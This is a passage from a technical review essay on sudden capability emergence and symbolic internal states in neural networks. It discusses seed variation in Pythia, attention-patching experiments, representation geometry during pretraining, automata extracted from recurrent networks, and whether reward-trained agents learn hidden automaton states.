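Training hundreds of large models is too expensive, so to test real language models Zhao and colleagues took Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5 and replaced its last attention layer and output layer with random weights. They did this 80 times and trained each copy on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. In the 0.5-billion-weight version, nearly all copies scored about 0% on MMLU when MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture. At a 10% share, the copies split into a group scoring near 0% and a group scoring 25% or more, and above a 20% share all of them scored roughly 25% or better. In the 1.5-billion-weight version, a 10% share was enough for every copy to reach that score. The copies' losses on MMLU questions also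 formed separate groups, while their losses on the training data as a whole had a single smooth peak.

Guessing among four options gives 25%, so the groups differ mainly in whether their copies learned to answer with one of the four letters. The copies also shared every layer except those Zhao and colleagues had reset, so they are not independent models, unlike the small addition networks.

A grammar experiment gives a better idea of what the groups are. Small transformers learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fit two rules equally well. One rule moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, and the other moves the first auxiliary. The first rule turns "The dog that can bark will sleep" into "Will the dog that can bark sleep?", and the second turns it into "Can the dog that bark will sleep?" With three layers, most of the 80 runs scored around 70% on sentences that separate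 the rules, so they applied neither rule consistently. With six layers, most runs consistently applied one rule and scored 100%, while some consistently applied the other and scored 0%.

This is a problem for part 4 of the claim, because identical networks trained on identical data learned opposite rules. More sentences with nested clauses in the data made the correct rule more likely, but some runs learned the wrong one even with the most favourable mixture.

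The two groups also resemble the coexistence of two phases near a first-order transition, where a finite system is sometimes in one phase and sometimes in the other. Researchers can't test this comparison by finite-size scaling when model size is itself the control parameter, but they could use data share as the control parameter instead and repeat the experiment at many model sizes.

### Copying attention patterns into an earlier checkpoint

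A run's final score doesn't show when an ability appeared. To study that, researchers need many checkpoints from many seeds, which *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) provides. It adds 45 training runs to the open Pythia models, giving ten seeds for each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. In these runs, training was highly consistent across seeds, apart from some outliers.

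That consistency doesn't extend to individual tasks. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave these models a string of tokens followed by the same string without its last token, which the model had to supply. They counted the ability as present if the model gave the right token the highest probability, and defined the point of emergence as the first training step at which it did. To estimate that step, they searched the 154 checkpoints of each run for the first that succeeded and took the midpoint between it and the one before. Their search method works only if a model that has succeeded doesn't fail again later, and they confirmed that this was true.

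All ten models with 160 million weights and all ten with 410 million learned the task, but some smaller models never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, though models of the same size learned it at widely different times. In the example run, the probability of the right token stayed very small for most of training and then rose sharply between two consecutive checkpoints. Probability is a continuous score, so pass/fail scoring did not cause this jump.

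To test what had changed, Baherwani and colleagues then ran the prompt through the first successful checkpoint and recorded every head's attention weights. Next they ran the same prompt through the preceding checkpoint, which still failed, and replaced one head's attention weights with the recorded ones, leaving the head's values and the rest of the network unchanged. They repeated this for every head and ranked the heads by how much the replacement raised the probability of the correct token. They excluded heads that had merely shifted more attention to the first token, a common pattern in heads that aren't contributing anything useful.

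Baherwani and colleagues restored most of the later model's performance in the earlier checkpoint by replacing the attention weights of the top 16 heads together. They plot the recovery for each task but don't give a single percentage. The effect grew with the number of heads replaced, so no single head accounts for it. In the copying task, two of the heads had become the two halves of an induction circuit. Their attention had been nearly uniform, but one came to attend to the previous token and the other to the token to copy.

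The same held for three other tasks: completing a word that had appeared earlier in the text, continuing a numbered list, and working out which of two people receives something, where the answer was "Mary" and the alternative was "John". Most seeds had not learned the last task even at about the size of GPT-2 small (124 million weights). In one seed that had, an attention head that used to attend heavily to "John" had moved most of its attention to "Mary".

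This is the most direct evidence for part 3 in pretrained language models. The earlier checkpoint could already use the right attention patterns, but failed because it lacked them. That fits the idea that several parts of a mechanism form without visibly changing performance, and the ability appears when the last one forms. However, the hard part of these tasks was working out which token to attend to, so supplying the later model's attention patterns nearly gives away the answer. Baherwani and colleagues also chose the heads by their effect on the same prompt, which probably makes the recovery look somewhat larger than it would on a new one.

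Each of the main results comes from a single prompt. Models learned to solve different prompts for the same task at different times, so averaging over many prompts could make the jumps look more gradual. To see whether the prompts relied on the same mechanism, Baherwani and colleagues compared the top 16 heads for different copying prompts in seven of the largest models. On average, the heads common to all prompts made up 23% of the heads that were in the top 16 for any of them, compared with about 5% expected by chance. In one model, the figure was only 7%. The models seem to reuse parts of a general copying mechanism rather than the same complete circuit for every prompt.

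The checkpoint spacing also limits the result. After step 512, Pythia's checkpoints are at most 1,000 steps apart, or about 2 billion tokens. The gradual rise in copying that Olsson and colleagues recorded in small models took about that long, so a similar rise could look instantaneous in Pythia. Patching between neighbouring checkpoints identifies what changed in that interval, but it can't show whether the attention patterns changed suddenly or in what order they changed.

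Baherwani and colleagues used small synthetic tasks so that they could intervene during training. In one, a one-layer transformer received 16 random bits and had to produce 16 new ones, each determined by whether three particular input bits contained an odd number of 1s. Loss fell in sudden steps, and the step they examined came as two attention heads together began attending to the three inputs for one output bit. When the researchers added a bonus to the attention scores of the correct inputs, the plateaus vanished and the network learned almost at once.

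In a second task, the network predicted the next row of a pattern in which each cell depends on three neighbouring cells above it. Without the bonus, the plateau grew with the length of the row, and with 512 cells the network made no progress in 10,000 steps. With the bonus, the plateau lasted about 100 steps at every length. So in these tasks the search for the right attention pattern causes the delay, much as Singh and colleagues found when they clamped parts of the induction circuit.

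Adding attention heads sped up learning in both tasks, perhaps because each extra head gives the model another chance to find the pattern. This would explain why larger Pythia models learn to copy earlier and more reliably. But the Pythia models tested all have fewer than half a billion weights and the tasks are simple, so the explanation may not apply to abilities such as multi-step reasoning.

### Probing eight model families

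*Probing Representational Emergence in Large Language Models* (2026), a master's thesis at Kennesaw State University, examines whether sudden gains across model sizes come with changes in representations. It covers eight families of open language models and 27 MMLU subjects, which gives 216 trajectories of accuracy against size. Linear probes trained on the activations of every layer in each model measure how well those activations separate right answers from wrong ones or otherwise carry information relevant to the task.

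Across the 216 trajectories, behaviour and representation were related, but the relation was graded and varied by model family. In trajectories with a strong jump, changes in probe results lined up best with the jump in accuracy. The probed information also became readable at an earlier relative depth, while the layers where it was easiest to read moved deeper. Trajectories without a jump sometimes had readable information in a few layers, but lacked the broad signal across late layers that accompanied strong jumps.

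This supports part 2 of the claim, though in a weak form. A phase transition should produce two distinct kinds of trajectory, but the thesis found a continuum. The 216 trajectories also come from only 37 checkpoints, four to five per family, so each jump is a difference between a few points. The 27 trajectories in each family come from the same few models, so they are far from independent.

Even a perfect match between probe results and behaviour would not show that the representation causes the ability. A language model computes its answer from the activations of its last layer, so if it gets better at a multiple-choice test, the correct answers almost necessarily become easier to read from those activations. A probe on late layers therefore partly measures the same capability again. Training larger models on more data could also improve both probe accuracy and test performance without one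 causing the other.

Information can also be present without the model using it. According to *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026), Snell and colleagues showed in 2024 that fine-tuning can bring out abilities in smaller models that otherwise seem to lack them. A probe may also learn the task itself, from activations that contain little more than a copy of the input. *TRACE for Tracking the Emergence of Semantic Representations in Transformers* (Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas, 2025) checked for this by training probes on networks with random weights, and those probes did little better than chance. In small transformers trained on synthetic English-like sentences, probe accuracy changed at about the same time as the number of dimensions in use and the curvature of the loss. The random-weight control makes it likely that training put the information there. Testing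 whether the networks needed it would require removing or patching it, as Baherwani and colleagues did with attention.

### Three phases of pretraining

Unlike probing, measuring the spectrum of a model's activations (how their variance is spread over independent directions) doesn't require choosing what information to look for. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) tracked this spectrum through the pretraining of two open model suites, OLMo-2 (1 and 7 billion weights) and Pythia (up to 12 billion). At each checkpoint, they ran 15,000 text sequences through the model and recorded the last layer's activations at the last token.

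They computed two quantities. If pₖ is the share of the variance along direction k, the effective rank is

exp(−Σ pₖ ln pₖ).

Four equal shares give an effective rank of 4, and shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% give 2.6. Effective rank is the spectral entropy that Truong and colleagues used for modular addition, expressed as a number of dimensions. The second quantity, eigenvalue decay, is the exponent α when the variance along the k-th largest direction is approximated as proportional to k^(−α). The tenth direction has a tenth of the variance of the first if α is 1, and a hundredth if α is 2.

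While the loss fell almost continuously, the geometry of the activations went through three phases. Their effective rank collapsed as the learning rate was ramping up, then grew two- to threefold over a long period, and finally the activations became concentrated in fewer directions again. In OLMo-2 7B, further expansion and compression followed late in training. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, applied after pretraining, also compresses the activations.

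Li and colleagues link the phases to different abilities. During the expansion, Pythia's predictions increasingly matched the frequencies of short word sequences in its training data, and the match was closest near the end of the phase. Accuracy on SciQ, a multiple-choice science test, rose through both expansion and compression. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions without answer options, rose suddenly and mostly during compression.

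The TriviaQA result may be weaker evidence for the claim than it looks, because Du and colleagues found no threshold on the same test, only smooth improvement in accuracy from the start as the loss fell. They gave their models a few solved examples in the prompt, whereas Li and colleagues gave none, so part of the jump may come from learning to answer without examples. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhao recommends comparing prompts with and without examples for this reason. The two studies also used different models and horizontal axes, so the comparison doesn't settle the matter.

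A toy model gives another reason to doubt that compression produces particular abilities. Li and colleagues reproduced all three phases in a model with linear features and no language. The model needed only some classes that were much more common than others, and fewer dimensions than classes. Language models meet both conditions, since some words are far more frequent than others and the vocabulary is much larger than the number of dimensions. The phases may therefore be a side effect of learning to predict words, and the abilities that appear during them may have separate causes.

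### An early collapse as a warning sign

A more ambitious idea is to use geometry to predict abilities. Billa (*The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, 2026) trained transformers of six sizes, from 405,000 to 151 million weights, on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. Billa computed the effective rank separately for each task, from the activations on 200 examples. The formula uses singular values, which are proportional to the square roots of the variances, so the numbers aren't comparable with those of Li and colleagues. The shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% would give 3.6 instead of 2.6. A model counted as having acquired a task once its accuracy stayed at 50% or more for three checkpoints in a row.

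In every model, the effective rank collapsed within the first 1,000 steps and then recovered. The lowest value depended on the task. For modular arithmetic, it was about 2 at every model size, which fits a representation that places numbers on a circle using two directions, a sine and a cosine. For the three hard tasks (addition, modular arithmetic and multiplication) at the middle level of difficulty, the collapse came before the ability appeared in all 54 cases across three seeds.

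But this perfect record mostly reflects the fact that hard tasks take longer to learn than easy ones. The collapse always came in the first 1,000 steps, and no model learned these hard tasks before step 2,600. The end of the learning-rate warm-up, at step 1,000, therefore predicted them just as reliably. The easy tasks had no such gap, because larger models learned them during the collapse.

Even the order of events depends on how acquisition is measured. For the model with 85 million weights, the collapse came first in 89% of hard cases when Billa defined acquisition by accuracy, in a table that appears to include all three levels of difficulty. The share falls to 22% if acquisition is defined as the point where the log-probability of the right answer has risen halfway to its final value. Billa reasonably prefers accuracy, because at that halfway point the models still got at most about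 15% of answers right. But showing that the collapse precedes an accuracy threshold doesn't show that it precedes learning.

Billa's probes run into the same difficulty. Just before acquisition, they could read the right output token from the activations 70% to 99% of the time, while the models got about half of the answers right or fewer. Billa takes this as a sign of hidden learning, but the probes are scored on single tokens and the models on whole answers. In the smallest model, the addition probe was right 75% of the time and the model 43%. A model that got each digit right 75% of the time would get a three-digit sum right about 42% of the time, so there may be little hidden knowledge to explain. For copying five tokens, the same calculation gives 35%, but the model scored zero, so the difference in scoring probably doesn't explain all of the gaps.

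Several predictions failed. The depth of the collapse did not predict which task a model would learn first, either among the hard tasks or among the easy ones. The local learning coefficient, the measure from singular learning theory, peaked around step 400 and then declined, with no distinct event before an ability appeared. Billa also tried to test causation by freezing one layer of the smallest model during the first 1,000 steps. With one seed, freezing the output layer delayed three-digit addition by 14,000 steps, while freezing the input layer brought it forward by 8,000. With another seed, freezing either layer delayed it. Without freezing, the same model took 7,500 steps in one run and 19,500 in another, so differences of this size may be due to chance.

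The geometry was more predictable. Across seven test sets, the ranking by effective rank was nearly the same in Pythia models with 160 million and 2.8 billion weights, and the lowest values were similar too. A small model can therefore be a good guide to how a larger one's activations will develop. It is much less clear that this helps forecast abilities. Billa's only hard test on a pretrained language model was a set of logic puzzles about putting objects in order. In Pythia-2.8B, the effective rank on these puzzles reached its lowest point at step 32. Accuracy was still zero at step 10,000, then rose to 24% at step 50,000 and 50% at the end of training. Pythia-410M's effective rank collapsed and recovered in the same way, also reaching its lowest point at step 32, but the model's accuracy never got above 28% and later fell to 4%.

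## Hidden state machines learned from labels and from reward

Some tasks are simple enough that researchers can list the few internal states they require and prove that the list is complete, which nobody can do for a language model answering an exam question. Researchers have trained small networks on these simple tasks, some from labels and some from reward, and compared the networks' internal states with those the task requires.

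### One state for many histories

A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed, finite set of states. It begins in one of them, and each input symbol moves it to a next state according to a table. The automaton for parity, the task that Pollack's network learned, has two states:

| Current state | After reading 0 | After reading 1 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | Even | Odd | 0 |
| Odd | Odd | Even | 1 |

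The input histories 01 and 10 each contain a single 1, so both leave the automaton in the odd state. Whatever digits come next, the right answer is the same for both, so the machine doesn't need to distinguish them. The histories 01 and 11 need different states because their right answers already differ. In general, two histories can share a state if no continuation requires different outputs. For parity, this rule sorts infinitely many histories into two groups.

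This gives "symbolic structure" an exact meaning. A network's activations after 01 and 10 should be the same or nearly so, those after 01 and 11 should differ, and each new digit should change the activations as the table specifies. Recurrent networks suit this test because they hold everything they retain from a string in one list of activations, the hidden state.

### Learning parity from labels

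Van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, trained a recurrent network with 100 hidden units on every string of up to ten digits (about 2,000 strings), each labelled with its parity. The trained network was also accurate on much longer strings, up to 10,000 digits, the longest they tested, although the training loss did not penalise errors on them.

To see how this happened, they extracted an automaton from the network at every epoch. They recorded the hidden state after each training string and treated two hidden states as the same if the distance between them was below 1% of the standard deviation of all hidden states. They then found the transitions by feeding the network a 0 and a 1 from each state.

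The automaton had few states at first, because small random weights produce similar activations for every string. It then grew into a complete tree with a separate state for each string, which is a form of memorising. Around the time the training loss reached zero, states began to merge. Once enough had merged for every transition to lead to an existing state, the automaton was finite, and the loss on test strings of all lengths fell suddenly and at the same time.

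The final automaton still had far more than two states. A standard algorithm that combines states with identical future outputs reduced it to exactly the two-state parity machine. All 103,460 pairs of hidden states that merged came from histories with the same correct answers for every continuation. The average distance between hidden states never fell during training, so the mergers are not a side effect of the activations shrinking as a whole.

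Van Rossem and Saxe's explanation begins with two histories that have similar hidden states and require the same output, which the network already gets right for one of them. Similar hidden states give similar outputs, so moving the other history's hidden state closer to that of the correct one reduces its error. Gradient descent can therefore pull the two hidden states together even though the loss contains no term for merging them.

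In their mathematical model, the squared distance between the two hidden states at the end of training is

d² = A/2 + √(A²/4 + B), where A = d₀² − kNs and B = kNΔ.

Here d₀ is the distance at the start, and N is the number of continuations of these histories in the training data. Δ is the average squared difference between the correct outputs for the two histories after the same continuation, and s measures how steeply the network's initial outputs vary with the hidden state. k is how fast training moves the hidden states, relative to how fast it changes how the network turns them into outputs. The pair merges if Δ is zero and A is negative.

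For example, when d₀² = 0.01, s = 0.5 and k = 0.001, and the right outputs always agree, ten continuations reduce the squared distance to 0.005 and more than 20 merge the pair completely. With the same values, if the right outputs differ (Δ = 1), 40 continuations push the pair apart to a squared distance of about 0.195.

The starting weights matter because they determine how close together the hidden states begin. For histories that agree, the condition becomes roughly

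N · G^(n−m) > C,

where G is the factor, below 1, by which each step of the untrained network shrinks distances. The length of the shorter history is m, the length of the shortest continuation is n, and C is an unknown constant. If G is 0.5, adding a digit to both histories halves the number of continuations needed. Short histories may therefore never merge, which explains the redundant states in the final automaton.

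The condition also predicts a threshold, and van Rossem and Saxe found a sharp one when they varied the size of the training set and the scale of the starting weights. Every network fitted its training data, but accuracy on strings of 100 digits jumped from 50% to 100% once the training set was large enough and the starting weights were small enough. The theory doesn't predict where the threshold lies, because C is unknown.

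Van Rossem and Saxe call this a phase transition. The amount of data and the weight scale could serve as control parameters, and the number of states as an order parameter. But Van Rossem and Saxe did not check whether the boundary sharpens as the system grows, so it is unproven that this is a phase transition in the strict sense.

The experiment is nevertheless the best support so far for the first three parts of the claim together. Performance on long strings rises abruptly, the hidden states reorganise at the same stage of training, and the causal link follows almost from logic alone. If two histories leave the network in exactly the same hidden state, it must respond identically to any later input. Real hidden states match only approximately, but the network still answered correctly over 10,000 digits, during which small differences could have grown.

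The result also partly supports the idea that symbols are an attractor of training. Networks trained on randomly generated automata with up to seven states behaved similarly, so the result is not specific to parity. But a tree can fit the training data as well as a finite machine can, and training produces the machine only on one side of the boundary. Varma and colleagues found a similar dependence on data in their ungrokking experiments. Since all these networks learned from labels, their symbolic structure can't be due to reward.

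It is unclear how much of this applies to transformers, which have no single hidden state that passes from one step to the next. In a one-layer transformer trained on modular subtraction, van Rossem and Saxe found no clear merging of hidden activations, but the attention patterns first multiplied and then merged. These counts are sensitive to a hand-picked distance threshold. A much larger or smaller threshold makes the network appear to have either a single state or every possible state throughout training.

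### Exact machines and hidden rearrangements

A network can also learn a state machine that provably never makes a mistake. Anselmi (2026), in *Exact Solutions and Topological Phase Transitions to Boolean Logic in Minimal RNNs*, trained tiny recurrent networks to add two binary numbers digit by digit, which requires storing whether there is a 1 to carry. With as few as two hidden units and 16 training sums, the loss suddenly fell to zero.

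Anselmi proved that in such solutions the hidden states occupy separate compact zones, and each input moves every point of a zone into the interior of the correct next zone. Small errors therefore cannot accumulate, however long the numbers are. In the terms used earlier, the zones are attractors of computation and meet the definition of a symbol almost perfectly.

The evidence that training is naturally drawn to the exact solutions is weaker. Anselmi used a custom loss designed to push networks out of approximate solutions, and writes that ordinary training typically gets stuck in these. The exact solutions also fill whole regions of weight space, so a network still adds correctly after small changes to its weights. This doesn't show that training will reach those regions, though Anselmi gives it as the reason a suitably optimised network "inevitably converges" to an exact solution.

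A network's internal states can also reorganise abruptly without an immediate gain in accuracy. In one run in *Understanding and controlling the geometry of memory organization in RNNs*, a network had to remember two numbers from a stream and report their sum. Around epoch 800, training rearranged the states in which the network's activity nearly stops changing. The loss briefly spiked, but accuracy did not improve until a second rearrangement near epoch 2,500, which extended the structure formed in the first. Looking for internal changes only when accuracy improves would therefore miss the first rearrangement.

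*Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training* (2023) gives a mathematical explanation for such spikes. It proves that, in one class of recurrent networks, certain bifurcations make the loss gradient tend towards infinity or zero. A change in the network's attractors can therefore cause a sudden jump in the loss, which may either disrupt learning or advance it.

### Reward and oscillating attractors

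Part 4 of the claim is that reward in particular drives networks towards symbolic attractors. Kononov and colleagues made the most direct comparison between reward and labels. They trained recurrent networks of 250 units with one or the other to judge whether one of two noisy signals was positive or negative.

To find a network's attractors, they held the input constant for much longer than in training and let the activity settle. Each unit is either silent or linear, so as long as the same units stay active, every step multiplies the activity by a fixed matrix and adds a constant. The matrix's leading eigenvalue, the one with the largest magnitude, determines what happens to a small disturbance. If the magnitude is 0.9, the disturbance shrinks to 35% of its size in ten steps, and the activity returns to a resting state, or fixed point. If the leading eigenvalues are a complex pair of magnitude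 1.05, the disturbance rotates and grows to 163% in the same time. It stops growing when units switch on or off, and the activity keeps oscillating.

Kononov and colleagues classify the second case as quasi-periodic, meaning that several rhythms combine into a pattern that never exactly repeats. The eigenvalues show that the resting state is unstable, but not whether the pattern is quasi-periodic or a simple repeating cycle.

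The oscillations that distinguished the reward-trained networks were most common when the signals were weak and the decision was hard. Wider starting weights made oscillation much more common in these networks but had almost no effect in networks trained on labels, which nearly always settled at fixed points. The sensitivity to starting weights under reward fits poorly with part 4, because an attractor of training should reduce their influence.

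During training with reward, the two discrete decision states formed abruptly as accuracy rose from its plateau, along with two opposing groups of units, one for each sign of the signal. The continuous surface that encodes the incoming evidence changed gradually and began to stretch before the decision states separated.

The two decision states are only modest evidence that reward produces symbols, because the task offers two choices and the network has to hold one of them. Kononov and colleagues believe that the oscillations help, but they didn't disrupt them to see whether performance suffered. They also compared only one reward algorithm with one label-based method, on two versions of the same task, so the difference might come from details of the algorithms.

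An earlier comparison suggests the opposite. McMahan, Kleinman and Kao (2021), in *Learning rule influences recurrent network representations but not attractor structure*, trained 1,920 networks of 50 units on similar tasks with four learning rules. Two of the rules adjusted the weights using only a score. One was a genetic algorithm that repeatedly kept the best 5 of about 50 networks and made noisy copies of them. The other strengthened or weakened connections depending on whether a trial went better or worse than average. The remaining two used the correct outputs directly.

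The layout of the fixed points was indistinguishable across all four learning rules. A clustering score, which is near 0 if the learning rule makes no difference and near 1 if it separates the networks cleanly, stayed near 0 for the fixed points but reached 0.44 for activation geometry. In harder versions of the task with up to six signals, only the genetic algorithm and ordinary gradient descent still succeeded.

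These findings are compatible because McMahan and colleagues searched only for fixed points and would have missed oscillations. Their scores also measured the distance from the correct output, which is more informative than a reward based only on success or failure. Neither experiment shows reward producing more discrete structure than labels do.

### Testing whether reward teaches the state

In both comparisons, researchers had to work out afterwards which internal states mattered. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) avoids this by having an agent steer a known finite automaton whose state is hidden from it. At each step the automaton reads one symbol, which the agent chooses half the time on average and the environment draws at random otherwise. The agent observes every symbol, whether it controls the current step, and how many steps remain. Episodes last 4 to 32 steps in training.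 At the end of each episode, the agent receives a reward of 1 if the automaton is in an accepting state and 0 otherwise.

Since the automaton is known, Allchin can calculate how often perfect play would succeed. Let V(q, r) be the best achievable chance of success from state q with r steps left. At the end, V is 1 for accepting states and 0 for the rest. Working backwards,

V(q, r) = ½ · (best V over the possible next symbols) + ½ · (average V over them),

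where each V on the right is for the resulting state with r − 1 steps left.

On parity, the agent must end in the even state. If it controls the last step and knows the current state, it always succeeds, and otherwise it succeeds half the time. The best possible success rate is therefore ½ · 1 + ½ · 0.5 = 0.75, and earlier moves can't improve it. Oracle-normalised reward is the agent's success rate divided by this optimum. Random play succeeds half the time, so it scores 0.5/0.75 = 0.67. An agent scoring 0.66 has therefore learned nothing, though it might appear to have learned most of the task.

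The second measurement uses a state probe, which is a linear probe for the automaton's true state. It is the probe's accuracy minus the accuracy of always guessing the most common state. Allchin also trained the same kind of recurrent network, with about 63,000 weights, directly on the true states, and it predicted them perfectly, even on sequences four times longer than those in training. So if the probe fails after training with reward, the network could have represented the state but didn't learn to.

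Allchin compared two reward algorithms. A2C raises the probability of actions in episodes that went better than expected. PPO, which Kononov and colleagues also used, reuses each batch of episodes several times while limiting how much each update can change the agent's behaviour. In the table, "equal credit" means every action in an episode receives the same credit for the final reward, and "discounted credit" means earlier actions receive less. In the mod-3 task, the agent must end with a binary number divisible by 3. The hidden state is the remainder when the number so far is divided by 3, and reading a digit b changes remainder r to the remainder of 2r + b.

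| Training | Parity: reward | Parity: probe gain | Mod-3: reward | Mod-3: probe gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | 0.67 | – | 0.48 | – |
| A2C, equal credit | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| The same, five times the training | 0.67 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.34 |
| PPO, equal credit | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.96 | 0.34 |
| PPO, discounted credit | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.21 |

For comparison, when an extra loss trained the agent to predict the true state, the probe gain was 0.28 on parity and 0.36 on mod-3.

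On mod-3, A2C needed more training, and reward and state then improved together. The published curves average ten runs, so they don't show whether individual runs improved abruptly. On parity, giving A2C five times as much training made no difference. PPO did better, scoring 0.80, but that is only about 40% of the way from random to perfect play, and its 95% interval of ±0.11 nearly reaches the random baseline. So the same kind of network that can learn parity perfectly from labels may learn almost nothing about it from reward.

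### Automata that never forget

A task's difficulty seems to depend more on the automaton's structure than on its size. In parity, a 1 swaps the even and odd states and a 0 leaves both unchanged, so neither symbol sends two different states to the same next state. Allchin calls such machines permutation automata. Another two-state machine records whether the last digit was a 0. In that machine, each digit sends both states to the same next state, so an agent can track the state by remembering only the last digit. Agents trained with PPO learned this machine easily.

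This property is separate from the merging that van Rossem and Saxe observed, in which a network learns to give equivalent histories the same hidden state. Parity requires that merging. In a permutation automaton, however, two histories that lead to different states still do so after the same symbols are added to both, so the agent must always keep track of the state.

Allchin tested the idea on 153 random automata with three to seven states, training five PPO agents on each. An automaton counted as a failure if the state probe, averaged over its agents, achieved less than half of the possible gain over guessing. Of the 103 permutation automata, 86 failed, compared with 20 of the 50 others. Moving the cutoff or using a nonlinear probe changed little. Allchin oversampled permutation automata, so the rate of 86 in 103 doesn't measure how common such failures are. The group predicted to be hardest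 makes up only about 1% of random automata that pass the same screening.

Realistic examples suggest that the problem is real but limited. The probe performed at chance on a 20-state automaton that Allchin derived from the checksum rule for product barcodes. But all seven automata derived from records of business and medical processes were of the other kind, and agents learned them.

Allchin's proposed explanation is that reward gives the agent almost no information about which early actions deserve credit until it has learned to respond to what happens afterwards. In the parity task, a single random symbol later in the episode makes the even and odd states equally likely at the end. Unless the agent responds to that symbol, an earlier action affects the reward only if the agent controls every remaining step. With ten steps left, the chance of that is (1/2)¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000.

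This resembles the plateaus in earlier sections, where each part of a mechanism was of little use without the others. An agent gains little from tracking the state until it acts on that information, and it can't act on a state it doesn't track. However, the calculation applies only to agents that ignore later symbols, so it explains why learning starts slowly but doesn't prove that learning must fail. Allchin found no structural explanation for the 20 failures among the other automata.

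Agents rarely earned high reward without representing the state. Of the 106 automata that failed the probe, only two had agents averaging 0.85 or more of the best possible reward. But representing the state doesn't guarantee the ability that depends on it. On a task that requires ending with the digits 1000, the probe gain was 0.62 but the reward was only 0.41, less than half of the optimum.

### How much the training signal reveals

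The labels in van Rossem and Saxe's parity task reveal far more about the state than the reward in Allchin's task does. In the parity task, the label is the state, and every string of up to ten digits has one. Allchin's agent receives one number per episode, about half the symbols are random, and even perfect play fails a quarter of the time. This difference is separate from whether the signal is a label or a reward, so the results don't show that networks learn symbolic state from labels but not from reward.

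When Allchin made the reward more informative, the agents learned the state. Adding a reward at each step, based on how much the move had changed the best achievable chance of success, raised PPO's probe gain to 0.30 on parity and 0.35 on mod-3, about as high as the gain from training on the true state. Reward alone can therefore produce the representation, but designing this kind of reward requires already knowing the automaton.

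More informative observations also helped. On mod-5, agents rewarded only at the end earned a reward of 0.50 in one set of three runs and 0.72 in another set of five. Allchin then added a second symbol to each observation, which revealed the true state 10% of the time and was otherwise noise. Reward rose to 0.90 and the probe gain to 0.38. Also training the network to predict this symbol raised reward to 0.93 and the probe gain to 0.47. Most of the improvement came from the observations, but the prediction loss raised reward on long sequences from 0.61 to 0.80.

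Other agents that learn by prediction also encode the state well. In *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (2026), a separate predictor network supplies the agent's memory. A linear classifier read the automaton's state from the predictor with more than 99% accuracy on two tasks for a simulated four-legged robot and 94% accuracy on a grid task.

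The states a network learns from reward may also be continuous. Lambrechts and Bolland (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, trained recurrent networks to estimate the future reward of each action in partly hidden environments. As the networks learned, their activations came to reflect beliefs, the probabilities of the possible hidden states given everything observed so far. Information about hidden variables that didn't matter for reward declined. Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, also found belief-like activity in a network trained to predict reward. Reward does select which information the network keeps, but a belief can shift gradually, for example from 50% to 51%, so it isn't a symbol in the sense of a discrete state.

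Even Allchin's successful agents may lack discrete states, because a linear probe can separate odd from even histories while the activations for 01 and 10, which are both odd, remain far apart. Van Rossem and Saxe measured those distances in networks trained on labels, but none of these studies measured them in networks trained on reward. The evidence so far that reward produces a true state machine is therefore much weaker than the evidence that it can make the right state readable by a probe.

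It is also uncertain whether agents use the state that the probe reads. Allchin edited agents' activations to match a different automaton state and checked whether they switched to the action appropriate for that state. Seven agents trained with an extra loss switched in 32–68% of cases, compared with 0–21% after random edits of the same size. Five agents trained only with reward on another task switched in 4–47% of cases, and two of them did so no more often than after random edits.

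Allchin also ran a preliminary version with Qwen2.5-3B, a pretrained language model, on the mod-7 task with eight steps. A probe could already read much of the hidden state before any reward training. In five of six runs, reward climbed to roughly the best possible level, but it fell again in all five as training continued. One run returned to its earlier plateau and four dropped below random play, even though probes could still read the state in the two collapsed models that Allchin examined.

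## Sudden and gradual gains in reinforcement learning of language models

Most of the agents in Allchin's experiments started from random weights, but language models are pretrained before reinforcement learning, so they usually have some chance of solving a problem before they receive any reward. That initial chance largely determines whether reward produces a sudden gain, a gradual one or none.

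### Sample, check, reinforce

RLVR repeats one cycle many times. The model receives a problem, such as a sum or a programming task, and writes several answers, sampling each token from its own probabilities. A program scores each final answer 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. A training step then changes the model slightly, making the tokens of successful answers more likely and those of failed answers less likely.

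Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, groups all the answers to one problem. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward. If two answers out of eight pass, the average is 0.25, so the right answers get an advantage of +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. Many versions also divide by the group's standard deviation. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so a mistaken step in an answer that still reaches the right result gets as much credit as the sound steps. If all eight answers pass or all eight fail, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that group.

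### A jump without any reorganisation

Reward alone can produce a plateau followed by a jump. Suppose a model makes a single choice and gets it right with probability p. One adjustable number, the logit z, sets this probability through p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The expected reward is p, and its slope with respect to z is p(1 − p). If training follows this slope exactly, z grows at the rate p(1 − p), and p changes p(1 − p) times as fast as z does. Together, this gives

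dp/dt = p²(1 − p)².

When p is small, the model rarely makes the right choice, so it rarely gets the reward that would make that choice more common. Training on labels removes most of this delay, because the model sees the right answer at every step, however unlikely it was to choose it. With labels, the equation is dp/dt = p(1 − p)².

| Starting p | Time to reach 0.5 from reward | Time to reach 0.5 from labels |
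|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 108 | 5.6 |
| 0.001 | 1,013 | 7.9 |

When a model is trained with reward, its success rate always takes 26.6 time units to rise from 0.1 to 0.9. In a run that starts at 0.001, that is less than 3% of the time needed to reach 0.9, so the rise looks sudden on a plot.

This example is far simpler than a real language model. But it has no hidden activations, so no representation can reorganise, and its curve still has a plateau and a jump. A sudden gain under RLVR is therefore weak evidence of an internal reorganisation.

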